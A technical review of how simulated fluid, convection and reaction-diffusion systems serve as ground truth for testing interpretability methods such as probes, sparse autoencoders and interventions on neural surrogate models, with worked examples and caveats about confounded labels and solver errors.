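# Simulated physical systems as tests of interpretability methods

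## Simulated systems, the networks trained on them, and the methods under test

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Its methods use a network's internal numbers, or its responses to altered inputs, to produce an explanation people can understand, such as that a direction in the activations represents temperature or that certain pixels determined the answer. An automatic fitting procedure sets the network's internal numbers and nobody records what they mean, so researchers usually have nothing to check a plausible explanation against.

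Simulated fluids, convection and chemical patterns are attractive test cases for interpretability methods because the researcher has a record of the physical quantities behind each image. Suppose a network learns from videos of a moving fluid, and a method picks out a unit that becomes active wherever the fluid swirls. The unit might be detecting rotation, but it might equally be responding to the sharp contrast that swirls produce in the image, or to the part of the frame where swirls tend to form. With camera footage, it could take a long time to find out which. If the video came from a simulation, the researcher knows the fluid's rotation at every point and the viscosity set before the run. They can measure how closely the unit's activity follows the rotation, and can make new videos in which contrast and rotation no longer occur together.

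### Equations, solvers and trajectories

A partial differential equation (PDE) fixes how a quantity spread over space changes in time. The quantity is a field, meaning that it has a value at every point, as the temperature in a room does. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, describes a PDE as a constraint that the field must fulfil to be in a valid state. One of the simplest is the advection equation, the opening example of Koehler, Westermann and colleagues (2024) in *APEBench*:

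$$\partial_t u + c\,\partial_x u = 0$$

Here $u$ could be the concentration of dye along a narrow channel and $c$ the constant speed of the water. The solution is the initial dye profile, shifted by a distance $ct$. Few PDEs of practical interest have a solution that can be written down like this. For the rest, a computer has to approximate the solution.

A numerical solver replaces the continuous field with values on a grid of points a distance $\Delta x$ apart, and replaces continuous time with steps of length $\Delta t$. For water moving to the left ($c$ negative), a textbook scheme called first-order upwind computes each new value from the old value at the same point and the old value just to its right:

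$$u_j^{\text{new}} = \left(1 + \frac{c\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\right) u_j - \frac{c\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\, u_{j+1}$$

If the water travels half a grid cell per step, both weights are one half, so the new value is the average of the two old ones. Repeating the step gives a trajectory, the sequence of grid states that follows from one initial condition. The averaging slightly blurs a sharp edge at each step, whereas the true solution keeps it sharp. A finer grid reduces the blur. The fluid and chemical simulations described below come from spectral solvers, which write the field as a sum of smooth waves or polynomials and compute derivatives from those. These solvers are far more accurate on smooth fields, but their resolution is also finite.

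### Shear flow, convection and reaction-diffusion

Three families of simulation recur in this work, and all are available in *The Well*, a collection by Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024). The equations and parameter values here are theirs.

Shear flow arises where layers of fluid slide past each other at different velocities. In the simulated version neighbouring layers start out moving in opposite horizontal directions, in a two-dimensional box where whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other. The boundary between layers is unstable. Small ripples grow and roll up into vortices, and the flow may turn turbulent. The velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ obey the incompressible Navier-Stokes equations, and a tracer $s$, which behaves like dye, drifts along with the fluid:

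$$\partial_t u - \nu \Delta u + \nabla p = -u\cdot\nabla u, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

$$\partial_t s - D \Delta s = -u\cdot\nabla s$$

The Laplacian, $\Delta$, measures how much a value differs from those around it, so the terms with $\nu$ and $D$ smooth the velocity and the dye. The terms on the right describe how the flow carries velocity and dye from place to place. The coefficients are $\nu = 1/\mathrm{Re}$ and $D = 1/(\mathrm{Re}\cdot\mathrm{Sc})$, where the Reynolds number Re and the Schmidt number Sc are dimensionless. Re compares inertial forces with viscous ones, and when it is high, small eddies are only weakly damped. Sc is the ratio $\nu/D$, so momentum spreads ten times as readily as dye at Sc = 10 and a tenth as readily at Sc = 0.1.

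The dye does not affect the fluid's motion, since $s$ does not appear in the equation for $u$. Two runs that differ only in their Schmidt number therefore have the same velocity field, and a network that receives only velocity cannot tell them apart. Any detection of the Schmidt number in such a network would be a false positive.

Rayleigh-Bénard convection occurs in a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. Warm fluid is lighter and rises, cool fluid sinks, and the circulation organises itself into cells whose positions depend sensitively on the initial state. With $b$ for buoyancy, the upward force that comes from differences in density, the equations are

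$$\partial_t b - \kappa \Delta b = -u\cdot\nabla b$$

$$\partial_t u - \nu \Delta u + \nabla p - b\,e_z = -u\cdot\nabla u, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

where $e_z$ points upward. This time the carried quantity does act on the flow, through the term $b\,e_z$. The coefficients are $\kappa = (\mathrm{Ra}\cdot\mathrm{Pr})^{-1/2}$ for the diffusion of heat and $\nu = (\mathrm{Ra}/\mathrm{Pr})^{-1/2}$ for viscosity. The Rayleigh number Ra measures how strong buoyancy is against the two effects that oppose it, viscosity and heat conduction. The Prandtl number Pr compares the diffusion of momentum with that of heat. Multiplying the two coefficients gives $\nu\kappa = 1/\mathrm{Ra}$ and dividing them gives $\nu/\kappa = \mathrm{Pr}$, so either pair of numbers determines the other. It also follows that changing Ra at fixed Pr alters viscosity and heat diffusion together.

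The Gray-Scott system involves no fluid motion at all. Two chemicals, A and B, diffuse across a surface and react, and from a nearly featureless start they form spots, stripes or moving spirals:

$$\partial_t A = \delta_A \Delta A - AB^2 + f(1 - A)$$

$$\partial_t B = \delta_B \Delta B + AB^2 - (f + k)B$$

The term $AB^2$ is the reaction, which turns A into B and goes faster when more B is present. The feed rate $f$ sets how quickly fresh A enters the system, and the kill rate $k$ adds to the removal of B. Ohana and colleagues fix the diffusion constants at $\delta_A = 0.00002$ and $\delta_B = 0.00001$ and use six pairs $(f, k)$, each nicknamed for the pattern it produces: gliders (0.014, 0.054), spirals (0.018, 0.051), maze (0.029, 0.057), spots (0.030, 0.062), worms (0.058, 0.065) and bubbles (0.098, 0.057).

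### The Well and other collections

*The Well* appeared in December 2024. It holds 15 terabytes of simulations in 16 datasets, from bacteria-like active particles to merging neutron stars, and many of the studies that probe networks for physical content draw on it. All the data lie on uniform grids at constant time intervals, and each file carries its simulation parameters as metadata. The three families have these dimensions:

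| Family | Grid | Snapshots per trajectory | Trajectories | Parameters varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear flow | 256 × 512 | 200 | 1,120 | Re from 10⁴ to 5 × 10⁵ (4 values), Sc from 0.1 to 10 (7 values) |
| Rayleigh-Bénard convection | 512 × 128 | 200 | 1,750 | Ra from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ (5 values), Pr from 0.1 to 10 (7 values) |
| Gray-Scott | 128 × 128 | 1,001 | 1,200 | Six pairs of *f* and *k* |

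Each trajectory count is the number of parameter settings multiplied by the number of initial conditions. For shear flow, each of 28 combinations of Re and Sc is run from 40 initial states, which differ in the number of layers, the width of the boundary between them and the number of blobs of dye. Grid sizes for the same dataset can differ between studies. *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues, 2025) lists this shear-flow dataset at 128 × 256.

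Ohana and colleagues split the trajectories for each parameter setting into training, validation and test sets by initial condition. The standard split therefore tests a model on new initial conditions but not on new Reynolds numbers. This is reasonable for forecasting, but to find out whether a network encodes the Reynolds number as a continuous quantity or has only learned to recognise four kinds of flow, researchers need to hold out whole parameter values.

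Two other collections serve similar purposes: *PDEBENCH*, by Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues, with 35 datasets from 11 PDEs, and *APEBench*, which covers 46 PDEs and includes the solver itself. All three collections are designed to score prediction and none scores interpretation, so a study of interpretability has to supply its own questions. The main error measure in *The Well*, for instance, is zero for a perfect forecast and about one for a forecast that gives the field's spatial average everywhere. *PDEBENCH* does include inverse problems, in which a model must recover an unknown initial condition or parameter from later states, but it scores only the answer, not how the network reached it. *PDECheck*, a recent auditing tool by Shikhman (2026), also tests only outputs. It checks, among other things, whether a network's forecasts conserve mass and whether two short forecasts in a row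 agree with one long one.

### What the networks learn to do

Most networks trained on such data are surrogate models, which predict a simulation's next state in place of the numerical solver. Engineers want them because a solver can be too slow when a design problem needs thousands of runs. Köhler lists them as one of three ways to reduce a simulation's computation, along with simplifying the physical model and cutting the numerical work short. A surrogate reads one or more recent frames and returns the next. For a longer forecast, the user feeds its output back in as input. The upwind scheme above for the advection equation computes each new value from two neighbours with two fixed weights. A network with two adjustable weights, fitted to example trajectories, is a small surrogate of the same form, and anyone can read its method off its weights. Surrogates for turbulent flow have millions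 of weights, too many for a person to work out the method by reading them.

A surrogate that receives only frames has to infer the viscosity from the fluid's motion, to the extent that its forecasts depend on it, so one might expect to find the viscosity somewhere inside the network. Some surrogates, like the one Soares and colleagues trained on twelve datasets from *The Well*, also accept physical metadata such as material constants. Finding a constant inside a network that received it as input doesn't show that the network inferred it from the frames.

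Other networks are trained by self-supervised learning, which uses data without labels. The aim is to produce a useful representation (the numbers the network computes internally from an input) more than a forecast. *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems* (Qu, Morel and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main designs. One is the masked autoencoder, in which an encoder turns the visible part of a video into a representation and a decoder uses it to fill in the hidden part. Training minimises the squared error on the hidden pixels. The mask covers the same patches in every frame so that the network cannot copy a missing patch from the previous frame.

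A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) drops the pixels from the target. In the version of Qu and colleagues the encoder $f$ turns one short run of frames, $x_i$, into a representation, and a second network, the predictor $g$, has to guess the representation of the run that follows:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell\big(g(f(x_i)),\, f(x_{i+1})\big)\right]$$

If training minimized only the distance between guess and target, the encoder could give every input the same useless representation and the predictor would always be right. Qu and colleagues prevent this with a loss called VICReg, which adds two penalties to the distance. One grows when any component of the representation varies too little across a batch of examples, and the other grows when components duplicate each other. The argument for a JEPA is that fine pixel detail may help little in understanding the dynamics,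 and a network that doesn't have to reproduce it has more capacity to represent whatever drives the motion. A JEPA has no decoder, so interpretability researchers who alter its representation and want to see the result as a flow have to train one separately.

### Four kinds of method

Probing tests for a quantity that the researcher chooses in advance. A linear probe is a linear regression $\hat{y} = w\cdot z + b$ that predicts the quantity $y$ from the representation $z$ while the network stays frozen. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on some trajectories and measures the error on others. A low error shows that the quantity is readable from the representation, a property that *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) calls decodability. Probes can also be nonlinear. Qu and colleagues use an attentive probe, which also learns which parts of the representation to weigh most. A more flexible probe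 can find more, but a good score then partly reflects the probe's own computation. Readability is only one property of a representation, and *PDE-JEPA* (2026) distinguishes what physical information a representation contains from how it arranges that information and how easily a model can evolve it forward in time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose a quantity in advance. It is a small second network, trained on the first network's activations. In its common form it expands an activation vector $z$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{z} = W_d h + b_d$. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the size of the entries in $h$, so that nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column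 of $W_d$ is its direction in the activations. Researchers hope that single features correspond to things a person would recognise, such as a vortex or a rising plume. The SAE does not label its features, so a researcher looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and decides what they have in common. The contrast-or-vortex ambiguity arises at this step.

Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to a single output. For a simulated flow, the scores form a map over the grid, which can show such things as which regions mattered for a forecast at one point. One simple score is the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. Another is the change in the output when a patch of the input is replaced with a neutral value. The two can give conflicting results for the same network even when both are calculated correctly, which is part of why attribution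 maps are hard to check. For example, where the network's response to an input has levelled off, the derivative is near zero, even though removing the input would change the output a great deal.

In an intervention, the researcher changes the representation and watches the output. Usually this means replacing $z$ with $z + \alpha d$, where the direction $d$ may come from a probe or an SAE and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Readable Is Not Steerable* sets a demanding standard it calls steerability, under which the chosen quantity must change in the decoded output while nothing else breaks. In a simulated flow, a researcher can calculate whether both conditions hold. For example, doubling the velocity everywhere quadruples the enstrophy (the squared local rotation of the flow, averaged over the domain), but it also quadruples the kinetic energy. A direction that just amplifies the whole flow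 would therefore look like an enstrophy control to anyone who measured only enstrophy.

### Reasons for choosing simulated systems

Simulations provide exact labels along with the data. The metadata lists governing parameters such as the Reynolds number, and the dataset itself contains the complete state of the system. Other quantities can be calculated from that state without human annotation. For example, the two velocity components give the vorticity, $\omega = \partial_x u_z - \partial_z u_x$, which in turn gives the enstrophy. These labels describe the simulated fluid exactly, but they do not establish whether or how any of these quantities relates to the way a network computes.

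A simulator also lets a researcher change one thing at a time. For example, they can run the same initial state at two Prandtl numbers and attribute any difference in a network's activations to that change, which is rarely possible with photographs or text. Stored datasets allow fewer of these comparisons. Among the six Gray-Scott settings in *The Well*, only bubbles and maze share a kill rate, so only that pair isolates the effect of the feed rate $f$, and no pair isolates the effect of the kill rate. A probe that predicts $f$ correctly across all six settings could just be distinguishing the six patterns.

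Running the solver again fills such gaps and supplies test data that no network has seen. Koehler and colleagues distribute no fixed datasets because their solver regenerates each one in seconds on modern hardware, but its fluid simulations are limited to low to medium Reynolds numbers. Takamoto and colleagues call simulated data only "notionally unlimited", because producing them takes computing time, storage and specialised skill. All the Gray-Scott runs in *The Well* together took 33 hours on 40 processor cores. A single Rayleigh-Bénard run took about 6,000 to 50,000 seconds, and the highest Rayleigh numbers took the longest, so new data take less computing time to produce for calmer flows.

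## What a simulator can and cannot supply as ground truth

Ground truth is an answer that researchers know independently of the method they are testing. A simulation supplies several kinds, from a single constant in the metadata to the full equation of motion, and researchers can use each kind to check a different sort of claim about a network.

### Six kinds of record

Governing parameters are the simplest kind of ground truth. The experimenter sets them before the run begins, and each has one value per trajectory. All 200 frames of a shear-flow run share a single Reynolds number, so a dataset has far fewer independent labels than frames. If frames from the same run end up in both the training and the test data, a probe can score well by matching a frame to its run. *Readable Is Not Steerable* splits its data by trajectory to avoid this.

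The second kind is the state, meaning the value of every field at every grid point. Researchers can withhold part of the state from a network and test whether the network reconstructs it. For instance, the shear-flow files contain pressure, so a researcher can train a network on velocity alone and look for a representation of pressure inside it. However, the files don't always store the whole state. In the active-matter simulations of Ohana and colleagues, elongated particles push on the viscous fluid around them, and the solver tracks how many particles point in each direction at each place. The files keep only summaries of this, such as the concentration of particles and a measure of their average alignment. Two states with the same summaries can evolve differently, and a network trained on the files can't distinguish them.

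Derived quantities such as energy and enstrophy can be calculated from the state, but some derived quantities also require a convention. To count vortices, *Readable Is Not Steerable* looks for regions where rotation outweighs stretching, as measured by the Okubo-Weiss parameter. It applies a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations and ignores regions smaller than four pixels. A different threshold could give a different count for the same flow. A network that tracked vortices by another criterion would then score badly on this label, even if it represented the fluid correctly.

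Conservation laws and symmetries constrain whole trajectories. A two-dimensional fluid with no viscosity keeps its energy and enstrophy constant. In a box that wraps around at the edges, shifting the initial state sideways shifts every later state by the same amount. Researchers can check a network's forecasts against laws like these without looking inside the network. But each law holds only under certain conditions. A three-dimensional fluid with no viscosity need not conserve enstrophy, because stretching a vortex makes it spin faster. In Rayleigh-Bénard convection, the shift symmetry does not hold vertically, because there are walls at the top and bottom.

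The equation itself is also on record, term by term, so a researcher who extracts a rule from a network has something to compare it with. The comparison takes care, because the same physics can be written in several ways. The equations for shear flow given earlier use velocity and pressure. The solver in *Readable Is Not Steerable* works with the vorticity $\omega$ instead, and pressure drops out:

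$$\partial_t \omega + u\cdot\nabla\omega = \nu\,\Delta\omega$$

A network may well learn neither version, since it isn't trained on the solver's individual steps. The Gray-Scott solver takes ten steps between stored frames, and Ohana and colleagues often keep fewer than one step in a hundred for simulations that need very small steps. A surrogate trained on those frames learns the combined effect of the skipped steps, which usually has no simple formula even when the equation is short.

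For some systems, researchers also know how many variables a complete description needs. A rigid pendulum needs two, its angle and its angular velocity, however many pixels the video has. Methods that try to find the smallest adequate description of a system should arrive at that number. A turbulent flow has no comparably short list of variables.

### The network's own computation

The simulator provides no record of how a trained network gets from its input to its forecast. For this reason, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, call governing equations, symmetries and conserved quantities "partial reference points". A researcher can use them to identify what a network could have learned, but a network can forecast well without representing enstrophy, for example.

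The Taylor-Green vortex is simple enough to show this by hand. It is a regular array of eddies, each turning the opposite way to its neighbours, in a square box of side $2\pi$ that wraps around at the edges. Its horizontal velocity $u$ and vertical velocity $v$ are an exact solution of the Navier-Stokes equations:

$$u = \cos x \,\sin y \; e^{-2\nu t}, \qquad v = -\sin x \,\cos y \; e^{-2\nu t}$$

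The pattern keeps its shape as it fades. With a viscosity of $\nu = 0.01$, every velocity is multiplied by $e^{-0.02}$, about 0.980, in each unit of time.

Suppose two networks are trained to forecast this flow one time unit ahead. The first multiplies every number in its input by 0.980. Its forecasts are perfect, and it never computes vorticity, energy or enstrophy. The second adds up the squared velocities to get the energy $E$, multiplies $E$ by 0.961 (the square of 0.980), and uses the new $E$ to redraw the pattern with amplitude $2\sqrt{E}$. It makes exactly the same forecasts. The simulator's files are the same for both networks, and a probe that can square and add could read the energy from either one, since both receive the whole velocity field.

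To tell the two networks apart, a researcher has to change their internal values or their inputs. Changing the energy value inside the second network changes its forecast, while the first has no such value. Feeding both a different flow would also work, because the second would still produce Taylor-Green vortices. Researchers have started to change the internal values of large surrogates. Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) report linearly steerable representations in Walrus, a surrogate with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 physical scenarios, meaning that shifting its activations along a fixed direction changes its behaviour. Otherwise, a researcher can check an explanation directly only by designing the network or the task so that the correct explanation is known in advance.

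### Energy, enstrophy and elapsed time

The Taylor-Green vortex also shows how easily a probe can be credited with the wrong quantity. Its vorticity is

$$\omega = \partial_x v - \partial_y u = -2\cos x\,\cos y\; e^{-2\nu t}$$

Let $E$ be half the mean squared velocity and $Z$, the enstrophy, half the mean squared vorticity. The mean of $\cos^2 x \sin^2 y$ over the box is one quarter, and so is the mean of $\cos^2 x\cos^2 y$, which gives

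$$E = \tfrac14 e^{-4\nu t}, \qquad Z = \tfrac12 e^{-4\nu t}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -\nu e^{-4\nu t} = -2\nu Z$$

The last relation, $dE/dt = -2\nu Z$, holds for any unforced two-dimensional flow in a periodic box, provided the definitions of energy $E$ and enstrophy $Z$ both include the factor of one half or both omit it. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald omit the half and integrate over the domain instead of averaging, which rescales the enstrophy but leaves every correlation with it unchanged.

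At $\nu = 0.01$ and $t = 10$, the energy is about 0.168 and the enstrophy about 0.335. Enstrophy is twice the energy at all times, so a linear probe for enstrophy on this flow is a probe for energy with its output doubled. At a fixed viscosity, the logarithm of the energy is also linear in $t$, so any probe that reads the log energy also gives the time. More data from the same flow at that viscosity would not help distinguish the three quantities, because each one determines the other two.

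The viscosity poses a different problem because a single frame doesn't determine it. A faded vortex could be a very viscous fluid soon after the start or a less viscous one much later. Two frames a time $\Delta t$ apart determine the viscosity, since the ratio of their amplitudes is $e^{-2\nu\Delta t}$. In more complicated flows, a single frame may give some information about the viscosity, but *Readable Is Not Steerable* still probes for it using the representations of two consecutive frames.

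Varied initial conditions can separate energy from enstrophy, provided that the right thing varies. A stronger Taylor-Green vortex has more of both, in the same ratio. A vortex with eddies half as wide, $u = \cos 2x \sin 2y$ and $v = -\sin 2x \cos 2y$, starts with the same energy of one quarter but with an enstrophy of 2, four times as much, and both then decay four times as fast. At $\nu = 0.01$ and $t = 10$ the two flows compare as follows:

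| Flow | Energy | Enstrophy |
|---|---|---|
| Original vortex | 0.168 | 0.335 |
| Vortex with eddies half as wide | 0.050 | 0.404 |

A probe that had picked up energy would rank the original vortex higher, and a probe for enstrophy would rank it lower.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* varies its flows far more than this. Half of its runs start from 2 to 12 vortices with random positions, sizes and spin directions, and the other half from random fields with different typical eddy sizes. Even so, the log of the energy and the log of $Z/E$ correlate at −0.82 across the data. One likely reason is that the starting vorticity varies only by a factor of two, and among flows with equal vorticity, those with larger eddies have more energy.

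The study therefore adds 300 runs with no viscosity and the same starting energy, 0.2893, so energy is the same in every run and at every time. Enstrophy is also constant within each run but differs between runs, so a direction in the representation that follows enstrophy can't be following energy or elapsed time. It could still be following eddy size. No dataset can separate enstrophy from eddy size at fixed energy, because the ratio of enstrophy to energy, $Z/E$, is itself a measure of how fine the eddies are.

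Runs with viscosity need another correction because many quantities fall as the flow decays. A researcher can "partial out" time by predicting the quantity from time alone, then scoring the probe only on the remainder. Suppose the average log enstrophy one time unit into a run is 0.8 and a particular run has 1.1. The probe gets credit for predicting the extra 0.3, and a representation that encodes only the frame's time gets none. *Readable Is Not Steerable* does this separately for its two families of initial conditions. For a Taylor-Green vortex with one viscosity and one starting amplitude, the procedure correctly leaves nothing to predict, because enstrophy can't be distinguished from time in that data. The correction is strict, though, because even a network that did compute enstrophy would lose credit for the part that time predicts.

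### What a hit and a miss can mean

An interpretability method may find a known quantity in a network (a hit) or fail to find it (a miss). The table gives three possible explanations for each outcome, with an example from a decaying flow and a test that helps decide between them.

| Result | Possible meaning | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | The network uses the quantity | The forecast depends on an internal value for the energy | Change the value and see whether the forecast changes as the physics requires |
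| Hit | The quantity was present in the input | Energy is half the mean squared input velocity | Apply the method to an untrained network of the same design |
| Hit | The method found a correlated quantity | Energy or elapsed time passes for enstrophy | Use data in which the two come apart |
| Miss | The method failed | A linear probe can't square a velocity | Apply the method where the quantity is certain to be present |
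| Miss | The network doesn't have the quantity | A layer rescales every frame to the same amplitude and erases the energy | Try other methods, and check whether the forecast responds when only that quantity changes |
| Miss | The researcher used the wrong vocabulary | The network stores energy separately for each eddy size | Look for combinations of features or for other quantities |

The first two meanings of a hit can both be true, because a network may use something that was already easy to read from its input. But the hit alone is not evidence that it does. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, for example, one direction in the activations of an untrained network already tracks energy with a correlation of 0.948, which leaves almost no room for training to improve on it.

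Correlated quantities are especially likely to mislead when a method produces many candidates. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on one layer of Walrus and compared each feature's total activity with the enstrophy of a shear flow over a run. They shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times to see what correlations could arise by chance, and set the threshold at a rank correlation of 0.30. About 10% of the features, more than two thousand, passed. They take this as a sign that enstrophy does not single out particular features very well. The shuffling may explain part of the result, because it removes the steady decline of enstrophy over the run. Any feature whose activity also drifts downwards can then pass the threshold, whatever it responds to.

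Misses are harder to interpret, because a researcher rarely knows whether a method would have found the quantity if it were there. Suppose that a representation contains the amplitude $A$ of a Taylor-Green vortex, whose sign gives the direction the eddies spin, and that $A$ and $-A$ are equally common. The energy is exactly $A^2/4$, but the best linear prediction of it from $A$ is a constant, so a linear probe would not detect the energy.

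The problem of vocabulary arises even with a method that works. A flow's enstrophy is a weighted sum of the energy at each scale,

$$Z = \sum_k k^2 E(k)$$

where a larger wavenumber $k$ means finer eddies. A network could have one feature for the energy at each scale and none for enstrophy. A linear probe, which is free to add features together, would find enstrophy there, while a search for a single enstrophy feature would fail. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found subsets of features that recurred in similar roles in different shear flows, but only intermittently, and the features didn't map cleanly onto standard physical decompositions. Walrus may be using a vocabulary that physicists don't. The limits of a single layer and a single autoencoder could produce the same result, and the simulator has no record that would settle the matter.

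### Coarse labels

A label can be exact and still be too coarse for the claim that a researcher wants to test. Many of the datasets in *The Well* cover a grid of parameter values. In the four below, the number of distinct settings is small compared with the number of frames:

| Family | Distinct settings | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gray-Scott | 6 pairs of feed and kill rate | 200 |
| Shear flow | 4 Reynolds × 7 Schmidt numbers = 28 | 40 |
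| Rayleigh-Bénard convection | 5 Rayleigh × 7 Prandtl numbers = 35 | 50 |
| Active matter | 5 activity × 9 alignment strengths = 45 | 8 |

The usual score for a probe is $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average. The logarithms of the five Rayleigh numbers are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A probe could reach an $R^2$ of 0.75 for the logarithm from a representation that distinguished only the two calmest settings from the other three. With three groups (6 alone, 7 with 8, and 9 with 10), it could reach 0.90. Scores this high therefore don't show that a network has a continuous scale for the strength of convection, because sorting runs into two or three regimes is enough to produce them.

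The six Gray-Scott settings are an extreme case. If a representation puts the runs of each pattern in a separate, tight cluster, a linear probe can usually assign any six numbers to the six clusters. It could predict the number of letters in each pattern's name ("gliders", "maze") as accurately as the feed rate. A simple check is to assign each setting a random number and train the probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds, its success with the feed rate is no evidence that the network represents a feed rate.

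Some datasets offer no parameter to probe for at all. The planetary shallow-water runs in *The Well* differ only in their initial conditions.

A researcher who runs the solver can avoid the grid. *Readable Is Not Steerable* draws a new viscosity for each viscous run from a continuous range between 0.003 and 0.05. It also holds out Reynolds numbers between 286 and 389 from both training and model selection. A probe that had only memorised a few regimes should do poorly in that band. The band lies in the middle of the range, so good performance there shows that a probe can interpolate, but doesn't show how well it would do on flows more turbulent than any it was fitted to.

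### Errors in the solver and its equations

Labels can also be wrong about the data they come with. Ohana and colleagues warn that many simulations in *The Well* use a grid too coarse for their parameters, and that this coarseness acts like extra viscosity. They advise against using the collection to evaluate methods that infer viscosity from snapshots, and believe that most datasets of this kind have the same limitation. The advice matters for interpretability because a viscosity probe makes the same inference from a network's activations instead of from the snapshots.

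The effect is easy to calculate for the upwind scheme described earlier. The advection equation has no diffusion, but when the dye travels half a grid cell per time step, the scheme's averaging spreads the dye much as a real diffusion constant of $|c|\,\Delta x/4$ would. A network trained on the output might learn that constant, which would match the frames but count as an error if it were compared with the equation, where the constant is zero.

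Some simulations include terms in their equations for numerical reasons. The shallow-water simulations include hyperviscosity, a term that damps the finest scales. Ohana and colleagues describe it as largely non-physical and chose its coefficient to keep the simulation stable. In their simulations of a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one, the viscosity changes during the run so that the smallest eddies stay about as large as a grid cell. A method that recovered either term from a network would have found a real feature of the simulation that no real ocean or fluid has.

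Conservation laws also become less accurate at finite resolution. In the runs without viscosity in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, enstrophy gradually builds up at the finest scales the grid can hold, so the study keeps only the first 24 snapshots of these runs, compared with 64 for the others. It chooses its lowest viscosity by comparing runs on a 64 × 64 grid with runs on a 128 × 128 grid. At that viscosity the two still agree closely, with 95% of the errors in palinstrophy, which depends on how sharply vorticity varies from place to place, at 6% or less.

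Finer grids can't reveal a mistake in the program. The solver in *Readable Is Not Steerable* passed a set of tests that a version with the wrong sign on the advection term, $u\cdot\nabla\omega$, also passes. Both versions conserve energy and enstrophy without viscosity, obey $dE/dt = -2\nu Z$ with viscosity, and reproduce two exact solutions, one of which is the Taylor-Green vortex.

The algebra explains why. At the start of the Taylor-Green flow, the advection term is

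$$u\,\partial_x\omega + v\,\partial_y\omega = 2\cos x \sin y \sin x \cos y - 2\sin x\cos y\cos x\sin y = 0$$

and it remains zero as the flow decays, so its sign makes no difference. The other exact solution, the Lamb-Oseen vortex, is a single round vortex that spreads out as it weakens. Its fluid moves in circles along which the vorticity is constant, and the term is zero there as well. The conservation and energy tests are no better at catching the error, because advection moves vorticity around without changing the total energy or enstrophy, and that is equally true when it moves the vorticity the wrong way.

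The study added three tests that do detect the wrong sign. One compares the solver's computed rate of change with an exact formula, another checks which way a pair of vortices circle each other, and the third recovers the viscosity from the stored frames. Without them, the faulty solver could have produced a dataset. Its energy and enstrophy labels would have been correct, since they depend only on the stored fields, and probes for those quantities would have been scored fairly. The recorded equation would have been wrong, so a method that correctly extracted the reversed term from a trained network would have appeared to fail.

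## Reading known quantities out of trained networks

Probing directly uses a simulator's labels. *Denoising Hamiltonian Network for Physical Reasoning* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with simulated double pendulums, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Every run started from the same position, and only the lengths of the pendulums differed. The researchers trained a network to fill in missing moments of each run without giving it the lengths. Each run had a latent code, a list of numbers adjusted during training along with the network's weights. The researchers then froze the codes and fitted a linear regression to predict the ratio of the two lengths from them. Its error was much lower than that of the same regression on several comparison networks, so their network had stored the ratio in a more readable form.

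### The probing procedure

To probe a surrogate trained on shear flow, the researcher runs stored trajectories through the frozen network and records the activations at one layer. Most layers produce a separate vector for each patch of the grid. If the target is one number per run, the researcher must combine these vectors, for instance by averaging. The researcher then fits the probe on some trajectories and scores it on others, so that memorising individual runs doesn't raise the score. A researcher who tries several layers should choose between them using a third set of trajectories, because the highest of many test scores is partly due to chance.

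An attentive probe does the combining itself, by learning which patches to rely on. In its simplest form, with $z_i$ for the activations at patch $i$, it computes

$$\hat{y} = w\cdot\sum_i a_i z_i + b, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot z_j}}$$

where training fits $q$ as well as $w$ and $b$. The weights $a_i$ depend on the activations, so the probe can ignore calm regions and read only the vortices. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network of its own, and can square or multiply activations.

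Fine-tuning also changes the network under study. The researcher adds an output for the new quantity and continues training, either on the last layer or on every weight. Good performance afterwards may come from something the network already represented or from something it learned from the new labels. The term can be misleading because some papers also use it for fitting a probe on a frozen network.

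### Governing parameters in three flows

In March 2026, Qu and colleagues used attentive probes to compare several kinds of training. They took three systems from *The Well*: active matter, shear flow and Rayleigh-Bénard convection. For each, they trained a JEPA and a masked autoencoder called VideoMAE from scratch, froze them, and fitted probes to predict the two parameters that vary in the dataset. Each input was a 16-frame clip.

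They also tested two models designed for physics, DISCO (Morel, Han and Oyallon, 2025) and MPP (Multiple Physics Pretraining). In DISCO, a network of about 120 million parameters takes a few frames as input and outputs the weights of a much smaller network, which then produces the forecast. MPP is a surrogate that predicts the next frame. The errors below are mean squared errors, averaged over each system's two parameters.

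| Model | Weights trained on the labels | Active matter | Shear flow | Convection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Probe only | 0.079 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAE | Probe only | 0.160 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| DISCO | Probe only | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| MPP | Whole network | 0.230 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

JEPA's error was lower than VideoMAE's on all three systems, by 51%, 43% and 28%. JEPA also needed fewer labels. On shear flow, its error was 0.57 with a tenth of the labelled clips, lower than VideoMAE's 0.67 with all of them. Qu and colleagues conclude that predicting representations produces more physically informative networks than predicting pixels.

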